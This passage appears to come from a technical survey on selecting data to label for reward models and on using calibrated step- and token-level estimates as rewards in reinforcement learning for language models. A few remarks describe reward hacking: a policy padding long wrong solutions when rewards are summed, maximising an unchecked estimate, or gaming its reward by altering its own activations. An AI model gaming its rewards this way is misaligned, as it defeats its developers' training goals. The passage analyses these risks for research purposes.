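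On this view, expert judgement is scarce, so a model's uncertainty should determine which examples experts label. A poor uncertainty estimate can waste an expert's time, but the expert still decides the label.

### Uncertainty sampling and two kinds of uncertainty

In active learning, the model's current state determines which examples people label next. The best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples on which the model is least confident. For a yes-or-no classifier, these are the examples with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. People label a batch of them, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits uncertainty sampling to Lewis and Gale (1994). Other rules pick examples on which several models disagree, or those likely to change the model most. *When Self-Belief Misleads*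 extends the idea to choosing which answers to obtain during reinforcement learning.

Liu, Benjamin and Zador distinguish removable from inherent uncertainty, usually called epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. More labels reduce only the epistemic kind, but plain uncertainty sampling uses a single prediction, which doesn't separate the two. Disagreement between several classifiers is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but it can be present even when they agree, because classifiers trained on the same data can share the same gaps.

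### What step-level labels cost

A program can check a final answer with very little compute, but checking each step takes someone who can follow the mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 1,085,590 step labels on about 102,000 solutions. They kept around 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after removing quality checks and steps that labellers could not complete. Each labeller first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing in test questions afterwards and dropped labellers whose work got worse. Early on, labellers were spending much of their time on repetitive alternatives and long, uninteresting solutions, so the researchers changed the task to have them stop at the first wrong step.

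Machine labels cost less but still add up. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, estimate the cost from about a million solutions, which averaged 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. Their figures imply these costs per solution:

| Labelling method | Tokens generated |
|---|---|
| Eight continuations from every step | 22,100 |
| Eight continuations, plus one judgement by a reasoning model | 24,000 |
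| Four judgements by a reasoning model | 7,700 |
| One judgement by a reasoning model | 1,900 |

Labels from continuations are also noisy, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) confirms.

### Convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem, checked the final answers automatically, and ranked the solutions with their current process reward model. They then gave labellers the highest-ranked solutions with wrong answers, rather than choosing solutions by uncertainty. If a solution reaches a wrong answer and the reward model still rates it highly, the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. The automatic answer check therefore shows where checking the steps by hand will be most useful.

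After the switch, the share of labelled solutions that ended in a correct answer fell from 85.1% to 13.2%. The labels were still mixed, because 74.1% of the individual steps were correct.

Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much, to test the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. A small reward model ranked 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those selected, 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the remainder, right or wrong. The large model then labelled the selection for training other small reward models. By comparing trend lines, the researchers estimated that labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling them at random.

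That estimate comes from a simulation. Even in the simulation, the largest selection, 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Retraining the small selector as labels came in was unstable and brought no improvement, although the human labelling project had retrained its own selector between rounds.

### ActPRM

ActPRM, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, doesn't need to know whether the final answer is right. It trains a process reward model and selects its training data at the same time:

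1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a batch of unlabelled solutions. On top of it sit several small classifiers, called heads, and each one estimates the probability that a step is correct.
2. For every step, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the heads' estimates. The first step with a mean below 0.5 is the predicted first error.
3. A step counts as uncertain if its mean lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation is above 0.005. One uncertain step, up to and including the predicted first error, is enough to select the solution.
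4. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labels the selected solutions up to their first real error.
5. The reward model trains on these labels and ignores the rest of the batch.

The extra heads add little overhead because they share one large model. They start from different random weights, and a penalty for moving far from those weights helps keep them different.

Suppose a solution to x² = 5x has three steps, and the reward model has four heads. The numbers here are invented:

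| Step | Heads | Mean | Standard deviation | Uncertain because of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x · x = 5x" | 0.992, 0.991, 0.991, 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.0007 | – |
| "Divide by x, so x = 5" | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.011 | Spread |
| "5 is the only solution" | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.094 | Mean and spread |

The reward model places the first error at the last step. It rates the division as probably correct, but its heads' estimates differ by more than the threshold allows. ActPRM therefore sends the solution to QwQ-32B, which should mark the division as the first error because dividing by x loses the root x = 0. Training on that label lowers all four estimates for the division. If every head had given every step about 0.99, ActPRM would have skipped the solution and the error would have gone unlabelled.

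Duan and colleagues describe the condition on the mean as a test for aleatoric uncertainty and the condition on the spread as a test for epistemic uncertainty. The match is rough, because a mean near 0.5 can also come from heads that disagree. Using both conditions still worked better than using either alone. When they used only the spread, adding heads improved results up to about 32 heads.

The main test used 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, and measured performance on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. ActPRM reached 0.673 after labelling half of the pool, which matched the score from training on all of it and beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3 points. It finished at 0.680 after labelling 62.5% of the pool.

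The comparison with random selection slightly favours uncertainty-based selection, for two reasons. The random baseline is the full training run stopped partway, and if the learning rate falls during that run, a run planned for half the data might do better. The thresholds also came from a search over 12 combinations scored on ProcessBench itself, though most of the 12 beat the baseline.

The trained model then screened 1,061,763 new solutions and selected 563,030 of them. After further training on these, it scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5% and 74.3% for the best earlier models of its size. In a separate comparison, training on 256,000 of the selected solutions gave better results than training on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool.

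A method that looks for uncertain cases can still select 53% of the pool, because one uncertain step is enough to send a whole solution for labelling. If 8% of steps were uncertain, independently of one another, a nine-step solution would have a 53% chance of being selected. Most of the steps the labelling model processed would then be ones about which the reward model was already confident.

The total labelling cost was about 6% of the estimated cost for one of the earlier models and 23% for the other. Most of this saving did not come from uncertainty, since labelling every solution in both pools with one judgement each would have cost about 11% and 42% as much as those models' labels, respectively. Selecting solutions by uncertainty roughly halved that cost.

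No people labelled anything in these experiments, so the savings are in computation. The labelling model scored 81.6% on ProcessBench, which suggests a limit on how well a reward model trained on its labels could perform. With human experts, each avoided label would save more, but updating the model after every small batch would be awkward. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about preference data, where many people must label in parallel and frequent updates to a large model take too much computation.

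### Choosing which responses to compare

The response pairs used in preference training need labels too. The standard model of these labels gives each response a reward r. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, so equal rewards mean a probability of one half. DPO has no separate reward model and calculates a response's reward from how much more likely the language model has become to produce it since training began.

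Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose pairs in two stages. They first keep the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from eight sampled responses. They then generate two responses for each and label the pairs with the largest difference in reward. A large difference means that the model is confident about which response is better, and the aim is to find pairs where it is confident but wrong.

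They tested the stages separately and together on two models with under a billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the labeller. Win rates are in percent, against the untrained model for film reviews and against human-written text for summaries:

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
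| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Entropy contributed little, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the reward gap alone. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from the two-stage rule with newer models.

The size of DPO's updates helps explain when the gap rule should work. DPO weights each pair by σ(reward of the worse response − reward of the better one). For a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranked the pair correctly. For a tie, it is always 0.5. If the model's preferences were calibrated, it would be right about 95% of the time at a gap of 3, and the average weight would be only 0.09. Large gaps therefore produce larger updates than ties only when the model ranks more than half of those pairs wrongly. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes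 among the pairs their rule selected.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample five responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the preference in every possible pair, and choose the prompts where these predictions vary most. If one response is terrible and the other four are equally good, only four of the ten pairs show a clear preference, and the variance is about 0.10. If two responses are good and three are terrible, six pairs show a clear preference and the variance is about 0.15, although the largest reward gap could be the same in both cases.

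Guo and colleagues prove that prompts with low variance can produce only small DPO updates, though high variance doesn't guarantee large ones. In six comparisons, choosing by variance gave win rates 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than choosing by reward gap. They also trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and reached a win rate of 37.0%, while training on the whole dataset peaked at 36.5%. That experiment had no random 10% for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the selection.

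### What classical designs overlook

Many theoretical methods for choosing pairs borrow from the statistics of experimental design. D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about a model's parameters, while G-optimal design shrinks the largest uncertainty about any single prediction. Zhao and Jun object that both consider only the width of a confidence interval. To learn which response is better, one needs to know whether the interval for the reward difference includes zero. Take three invented pairs:

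| Pair | Estimated difference | Confidence interval | Half-width minus size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based on interval width picks A, although A's interval already lies above zero. Uncertainty sampling picks C, the closest to a tie. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule uses the last column and picks B, whose interval must shrink the most before it excludes zero.

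They show that the difference can be large. In one example, there are d unrelated pairs, all with a reward difference of 1 except for one with a small difference ε. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is roughly proportional to one over the square of its reward difference. A width-based rule labels all the pairs almost equally until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

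On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives, including random selection. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but nearly caught up. It did much worse on synthetic data in which the hard pairs were all similar, because it kept choosing them for labelling and learned little about the rest. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* offers one remedy by combining epistemic uncertainty with a measure of how diverse the chosen prompts are.

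Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, which requires many labels for pairs whose responses are almost equally good. When the true difference in reward is 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 labels of that pair to establish which response is better. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the answer would hardly matter to anyone using the model. Zhao and Jun leave open how much language models would improve if they were trained with these better reward models.

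### Sending doubtful labels and claims to people

People can also correct machine labels. Xu and colleagues have a language model label every preference pair, train a reward model on those labels, and sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong disagreement suggests a labelling error, because the reward model has learned the patterns that most of the labels follow. The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends the next group to people, then trains a new reward model and repeats. On two datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. The method depends on most of the initial labels being correct, so people also check a small sample of the pairs where the reward model agrees with the label.

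*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reuses human labels as examples for language models that label similar pairs. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to find errors in datasets that translate English sentences into logic. The models mark each translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and people concentrate on the likely errors. The "uncertain" mark combines the two kinds of uncertainty, because it covers both translations the model can't classify and sentences with several defensible translations.

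Reviewers can also check only parts of a text. *QuanReview* (Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine annotations of quantities in humanitarian documents and sends the conflicts to reviewers. Only 8% of documents needed no review. The others had an average of 5.4 possible conflicts each, so most of the saving came from reading less of each document.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, estimate uncertainty for each claim in a model's response, using a probe on the model's activations. In their example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The uncertainty is 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901", the only error, so a reviewer could check just the date. The probe's AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.944 across five models. However, the probe learns to predict how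 often a model's other responses fail to support a claim, not whether the claim is false.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) uses a language model to help build reference data from clinical-trial protocols. Two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and overruled the model on five. They also reviewed 24 items chosen at random from the rest and overruled it on none. This is consistent with low confidence indicating errors, but the sample is small. If the five errors had been spread at random across the 64 items, there would still have been about a 9% chance of all five falling in the low-confidence group.

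## The case for step-level and token-level rewards from trained estimates

Developers buy labels on individual steps to train an estimator that can evaluate new steps. The same estimator could also supply rewards while the policy trains. Proponents want this because checking only the final answer doesn't show which part of a solution made it succeed or fail.

### The credit problem

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalises the good steps of a failed solution along with the mistake. These errors average out over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful solutions, but this is slow. If an opening step raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, it takes about 200 rollouts with that step and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would show the difference after one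 rollout of each.

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR*, also argue that this crude signal makes solutions less varied. When every step of a correct solution earns the same reward, the policy settles early on a few safe solutions and its entropy collapses.

### Rewarding changes in the chance of success

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning before the final outcome arrives. Done carelessly, it changes what the policy learns to do. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this by paying for changes instead of levels. It assigns each partial solution a number Φ, its potential, and each step earns

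step reward = γ · Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a step simply earns the change in potential.

A natural potential is the estimated chance that the solution will end in a right answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partial solution this way, as the chance of success if the same model carries on from there. Here are two ways to pay for a solution whose estimates run 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2:

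| | Estimated chance | Paying for changes | Paying for levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – | – |
| Step 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Step 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The changes add up to the last estimate minus the first because the intermediate estimates cancel, so ten more steps of padding at 0.2 would add no reward. If each step's reward were the estimate itself, the same padding would raise the total from 1.1 to 3.1. A correct two-step solution whose estimates rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 1.0 would receive only 1.9, so the policy would learn to write long, incorrect solutions. Rewarding changes gives that correct solution +0.5.

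This cancellation also protects against bad estimates, provided there is a checker. If every finished answer has a potential of zero and the checked reward r is added at the end, the total for a rollout is r minus the potential at the start. All rollouts for a prompt share the same start, so the shaping subtracts the same amount from each and can't change which answers earn the most, however wrong the intermediate estimates are. Without a checker, the total depends on the estimate for the finished answer, and the policy learns to maximise that estimate.

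The guarantee covers total reward, and how much shaping helps with the credit problem depends on how the algorithm assigns rewards to steps. Suppose the checker marks the solution above wrong. If each step is credited with every reward from that point on, the three steps get −0.5, −0.7 and −0.2. Errors in the estimates average out over many rollouts, but the good first step is still penalized for what came later. If each step is credited only with its own change, they get +0.2, −0.5 and −0.2, which puts most of the blame on the faulty second step. The last step gets −0.2 because the remaining 20% chance of success is lost when the answer turns out to be wrong. With this second method, however, any error in the estimates directly affects the update.

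The second option doesn't need perfect calibration. An overconfident estimator that gives 0.90, 0.96 and 0.70 instead of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 still gets the sign of each change right, although it understates the first two changes and penalizes the last step too heavily, at −0.70 instead of −0.2. The estimator must rank successive stages of the same solution correctly, which ECE and AUROC pooled over many questions don't measure. Noise is a bigger problem, because each change is the difference between two estimates. With eight continuations per estimate and a true chance of success near one half, the standard error of a change is about 0.25, which is larger than the good step's reward of +0.2.

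### Process reward models as estimators

A process reward model scores each step, but its scores can serve as step-level rewards only if they estimate the right quantity. Suppose a model has to find the larger solution of x² = 5x, and it restates the equation, divides both sides by x, and answers 5. Restating the equation is valid but makes no progress. Dividing by x is invalid because it loses the solution x = 0, but it leads to the right answer. Rewards based on estimated validity would favour the first step and penalise the second, while rewards based on estimated success would give the first step nothing and might favour the second.

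Validity is the better target for developers who care about sound reasoning, but summing validity scores again rewards length, because every restatement gets the full score. Using the probability that all steps so far are valid as the potential would prevent this. But that probability can never rise, so no step could receive a positive reward, and the policy would get no reward for catching its own mistake. An estimate of success can rise again after a correction, as in the solution that Ko and colleagues traced, but it becomes outdated as the policy improves.

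Xu and colleagues trained small probes to estimate both the value and its changes from a model's activations. For the changes, they ran several continuations from each paragraph break, measured how often these succeeded, and fitted a probe to the differences. They trained and tested it only on changes larger than 0.3, which removes much of the noise but also most of the subtle cases.

Xu and colleagues then used this probe to guide models as they wrote solutions to MATH500. At each paragraph the model proposed four candidates, and they kept the one with the highest predicted change. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for choosing by the model's own estimates of whether its candidates were correct. They used the probe from whichever layer worked best, which may slightly inflate the result. They report how well their probes rank but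 not whether they are calibrated, and choosing among four candidates needs only a ranking. They did not train a policy on the signal.

Their results also point to a difficulty with rewarding changes in such an estimate. The value probes had an average AUROC of 0.67 from the question alone, not much better than the 0.62 from using the question's length, but mostly above 0.8 by the end of the response. Part of the change in the estimate during a solution therefore comes from the estimator becoming more accurate, and the reward would credit that part to whichever step coincided with it.

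Direct evidence for using process reward models as rewards is thin. In *TRAC*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) added two publicly available ones to GRPO when training Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 24.7% and 24.9%, against 23.7% for GRPO alone. The model attempted each of the 30 questions eight times, so one percentage point is only two or three of the 240 attempts. On AIME 2025, their table lists 27.1% for GRPO alone and between 20.4% and 23.0% for the five methods with finer rewards. The 27.1% figure contradicts their text and may be a misprint. If it is correct, every finer reward they tried lowered accuracy on that test.

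### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller test of trained estimates, using long factual answers. The goal was to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims takes a strong model with web search, which costs too much to run on every rollout, so the paper's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains probes to imitate that checker.

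Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, first wrote about 77,000 responses full of factual claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked about five million of these claims and marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, leaving the rest undecided. Gemma then maintained, retracted or corrected each unsupported claim. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the claim, while 69% of the retractions were good.

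These labels trained four probes:

| Probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Localisation | For each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | The chance that a claim is unsupported |
| Correction | The chance that a correction fixes the claim without adding a new error |
| Retraction | The chance that a retraction withdraws the right claim |

Training then repeats these steps:

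1. The policy writes responses to factual questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them. The first two probes use its activations to locate claims and flag those with an estimated chance of at least 70% of being unsupported.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 short replies, and in each one it maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
4. The frozen copy processes the replies, and the correction or retraction probe scores each repair. Gemma also checks them in writing, and vague repairs get no reward.
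5. The algorithm compares the 32 rewards with each other and updates the policy.

The frozen copy prevents the policy from gaming its reward by altering its own activations. RLFR handles the credit problem by splitting the task into small pieces. Each reward applies to a reply of about 180 tokens on a single claim, while a whole response contains about 65 claims.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, made up of 10, 35 and 13 percentage points. The per-response averages show where each part comes from:

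| | Unsupported claims per response | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no repairs | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting claims it repaired | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of the inserted repairs on the rest of the response. After being interrupted a few times to correct itself, the model makes fewer unsupported claims. Anyone who uses the trained model without the probes gets only the first 10 points.

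Much of the benefit also doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, made 31% fewer unsupported claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs reduced them by 39% in a single run. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the 58% reduction, though it clearly beat fine-tuning.

The 58% figure uses best-of-32 sampling. The model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, takes the most common action, and keeps the reply that the probe scores highest. With a single reply per claim, the reduction is still about 57%, based on the per-response figures.

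Training also had side effects. Before training, the model stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Afterwards it stood by almost none, because the scheme rewards good corrections and retractions but not maintaining a true claim. This does limited damage because the monitor wrongly flags only about one claim per response, and the 58% already accounts for it. In about 3% of responses, the repairs disrupted the text. In one, the model repeatedly discussed a real Supreme Court case and then retracted what it had said because it was not aware of the case. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most two points.

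Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so the policy may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without any penalty in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels on over 500 examples by hand.

They put the cost of computing rewards for 300 training steps at $3,818, about a ninetieth of the estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The lower figure excludes the cost of labels for the probes. At the same price per search, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 repairs would add roughly $58,000. A first run would then be five to six times cheaper than using Gemini, although later runs could reuse the probes.

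Calibration is central to the argument for RLFR. Prasad and colleagues plotted their probes' estimates against observed frequencies and found them well calibrated, but they report no ECE and did not try miscalibrated probes. The design relies on calibration for the 70% threshold and for comparing corrections with retractions, which different probes score. The scheme multiplies retraction scores by 0.65, so before any further adjustment, a retraction with an estimated 0.9 chance of being good scores 0.585. A correction scores higher only if its estimated chance of being good is above 0.585. An overconfident correction probe would therefore encourage the policy to attempt corrections it can't make. But the scheme also adjusts the retraction reward during training to keep a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, which would mask much of this error.

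The evidence that ranking mattered is better. When the original model wrote 256 replies per flagged claim, choosing among them by probe score repaired 34% of the unsupported claims that the monitor caught. Choosing by Gemma's own written grades repaired 22%, and using a single reply repaired 17%. In an earlier version of the project, training on written grades made the policy hallucinate more.

### Weighting a teacher's token rewards

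Labelling millions of claims is expensive, so other researchers look for a finer signal in token probabilities. Wu and colleagues get theirs from a second language model, the teacher. For each token the policy writes, the raw reward is

log(teacher's probability / policy's probability)

A token with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the policy gets a reward of +0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 gets −2.30. The reward measures how much more likely the token is under the teacher than under the policy, not the chance of success. On average it pulls the policy towards the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Even Qwen3-32B sometimes gave higher rewards to wrong solutions than to right ones.

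Their method, TRAC-GRPO, multiplies each token's reward by three weights between 0 and 1:

- The expertise weight depends on the teacher's average entropy over a reference solution to the problem. It falls from 1 at an entropy of 0.1 to 0 at an entropy of 1.0.
- The discrimination weight is 1 for a right rollout if its average log-probability under the teacher is higher than the average for the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The test for wrong rollouts is the reverse.
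- The confidence weight depends on the teacher's entropy at that token. It falls from 1 at 0.2 to 0 at 1.5.

The method adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, so the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. The teacher's entropy averages 0.4 over the reference solution and is 0.5 at the current token, and the rollout passes the discrimination test. The combined weight is then 0.67 × 1 × 0.77 = 0.51. In a wrong rollout, a token with a raw reward of +0.69 gets an advantage of −0.22, while one with −2.30 gets −1.76. The method still penalizes the failed solution as a whole, but it puts more of the penalty on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

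On the average of six mathematics tests, TRAC-GRPO beat GRPO by 2.0 to 3.5 points for five models and by 7.4 points for the sixth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GRPO is a weak comparison in one respect, because it gets no help from a teacher that has already been through full post-training. An experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base separates the effect of having a teacher from the effect of the weights. Accuracy is in percent:

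| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| + raw teacher reward | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| + teacher reward, expertise weight | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| + teacher reward, discrimination weight | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| + teacher reward, confidence weight | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| + teacher reward, all three weights | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| All three weights, rewards added before normalising | 26.8 | 22.2 |

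The raw teacher reward added little, and most of the gain came from the weights. All three weights helped on both tests, though the tests are small. The last row shows again the risk of adding rewards before normalising. A rollout whose teacher reward has a low weight then looks worse than its neighbours, although the only problem may be that the teacher is unreliable on it.

Wu and colleagues call the weighting "calibration", but they never compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Their closest evidence is a plot showing that the teacher's accuracy falls as its entropy on the reference solution rises. Weights based on this entropy kept 97% of the performance obtained by measuring the teacher's accuracy directly. The results therefore support judging a signal's reliability before using it as a reward, but they provide little evidence about calibration in the strict sense.

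Two features of the weights may work against the method. When every rollout for a problem is wrong, there is no correct one to compare against, so the discrimination weight defaults to 1 and doesn't reduce the teacher's influence on the hardest problems. The confidence weight also reduces the teacher's influence at high-entropy tokens, where Wang and colleagues found most of the useful learning happens. Still, results improved when Wu and colleagues added the confidence weight to the raw reward.

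### Adjusting the advantage by raw confidence

Uncertainty-aware advantage shaping (UCAS), from Xie and colleagues, uses self-certainty, the same raw confidence that Intuitor rewards, instead of a teacher or a trained estimator. A checker still decides whether each answer is right. UCAS first computes c, the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's confidence is above the average for its prompt (negative if below). It then multiplies the rollout's advantage by exp(−0.25c) if the answer is right and by exp(0.25c) if it is wrong.

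A right answer one standard deviation above average confidence thus keeps 78% of its advantage, while one that is one standard deviation below gets 128%. The pattern reverses for wrong answers, so UCAS gives the most weight to unsure right answers and confident wrong ones, whereas Intuitor reinforces confident answers.

A second stage subtracts up to 0.01 from each token's advantage, with the largest penalty for the tokens that have the highest raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, in that response. The penalty can't push the advantages of tokens in right answers below zero. It is tiny compared with typical advantages of around 1, yet this stage alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.5% to 52.7%. This may be because small penalties on thousands of tokens add up and slow the collapse in entropy.

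With both stages, that model reached 56.7%. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with four random seeds, and the average was 48.2% with DAPO and 54.7% with UCAS. The gain was largest on AIME 2024, but the other four tests also improved by about five points on average. The model also improved on programming and general knowledge, although it was trained only on math problems.

UCAS only partly addresses the credit problem. Its first stage applies one factor to the whole rollout. Its second stage penalizes tokens for certainty, without identifying which ones caused a failure. Near-certain tokens were under-represented among the damaging tokens that Ko and colleagues found, so the penalty falls mostly on harmless tokens.

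Xie and colleagues did not measure calibration. They plotted confidence before and after training, and it often rose on newly solved problems and tended to fall on those the model still got wrong. The method hardly needs calibrated confidence, because it uses only relative confidence within a group and the checker determines correctness. Xie and colleagues also didn't test the method with shuffled confidence scores, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on those scores.

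### Partial credit when every rollout fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, even if some were nearly right. *P2S* (Probabilistic Process Supervision) adds a finer reward for this case. Zhong, Liu and colleagues use it for questions with free-form answers, where exact matching doesn't work well.

The policy first sees the question together with the right answer and writes several chains of reasoning. The method keeps the chain that makes the right answer most probable and uses it as a reference. It then cuts each ordinary rollout into steps of equal length and scores each step except the last by

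log p(rest of the reference | rollout so far) − log p(rest of the reference | masked rollout)

where the rest can begin at any point in the reference, and the highest score counts. If the rollout so far makes the rest of the reference four times as probable, the step scores 1.39. The last step's score is the log-probability of the right answer. A weighted average that favours later steps turns these scores into one reward for the rollout.

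Because of that averaging, every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage. P2S can score a near miss above a hopeless attempt, but it can't reinforce the good steps of a failed solution while discouraging the bad ones. The score also measures how well a solution leads into one chain of reasoning, so an equally good solution that reasons differently may score badly.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, and on medical questions, comparing P2S with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. On DROP, average accuracy according to three judge models was 70.7% with P2S and 68.4% with fine-tuning and GRPO. On the medical questions, it was 24.3% with P2S and 22.4% with fine-tuning and GRPO, and the model already scored 21.8% before either kind of training.

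They did not measure calibration, but they did test how much the quality of the signal mattered on DROP:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% |
| Process and outcome rewards simply added together | 69.9% |
| No process reward | 68.4% |
| Equal weights for early and late steps | 68.0% |
| Reference chain chosen at random | 66.2% |

Choosing the reference at random made the process reward harmful on balance, even though the policy had been given the right answer when it generated every candidate. Weighting all steps equally also removed the benefit.

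## Do token probabilities track correctness?

Every use of raw confidence described so far relies on some link between confidence and correctness. Evidence for this link is good in some settings and poor in others, partly because studies define "correct" differently.

### Multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training.

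Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated that test on open models from five providers. In most model families, though not in Mistral's, instruction tuning put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and their probabilities concentrated on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options and their probabilities stayed spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training configurations.

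*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews two proposed causes of this overconfidence. Reward models used in preference training tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are right, so the policy learns to be overconfident. Optimising for the preferred answer can also lower the probability of alternatives that might be correct.

Calibration also depends on the stage of training. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the ECE of OLMo-2's average token probability on TriviaQA rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in models built on Mistral-7B, where the version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They expect this because supervised fine-tuning minimises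 the log score, which is a proper scoring rule, while DPO's loss is not.

### Matching a reference token

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) estimated how often tokens at each confidence level are correct, counting a token as correct if it matched the next token of a reference solution. They fed the solutions to models, grouped the positions by the probability of the most likely token, and counted how often the reference token ranked first, second and so on in the model's predictions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at positions where the top probability was above 0.8, the reference token ranked first 90.7% of the time and second 3.9% of the time. Models of every size tested were wrong much more often at low-confidence positions.

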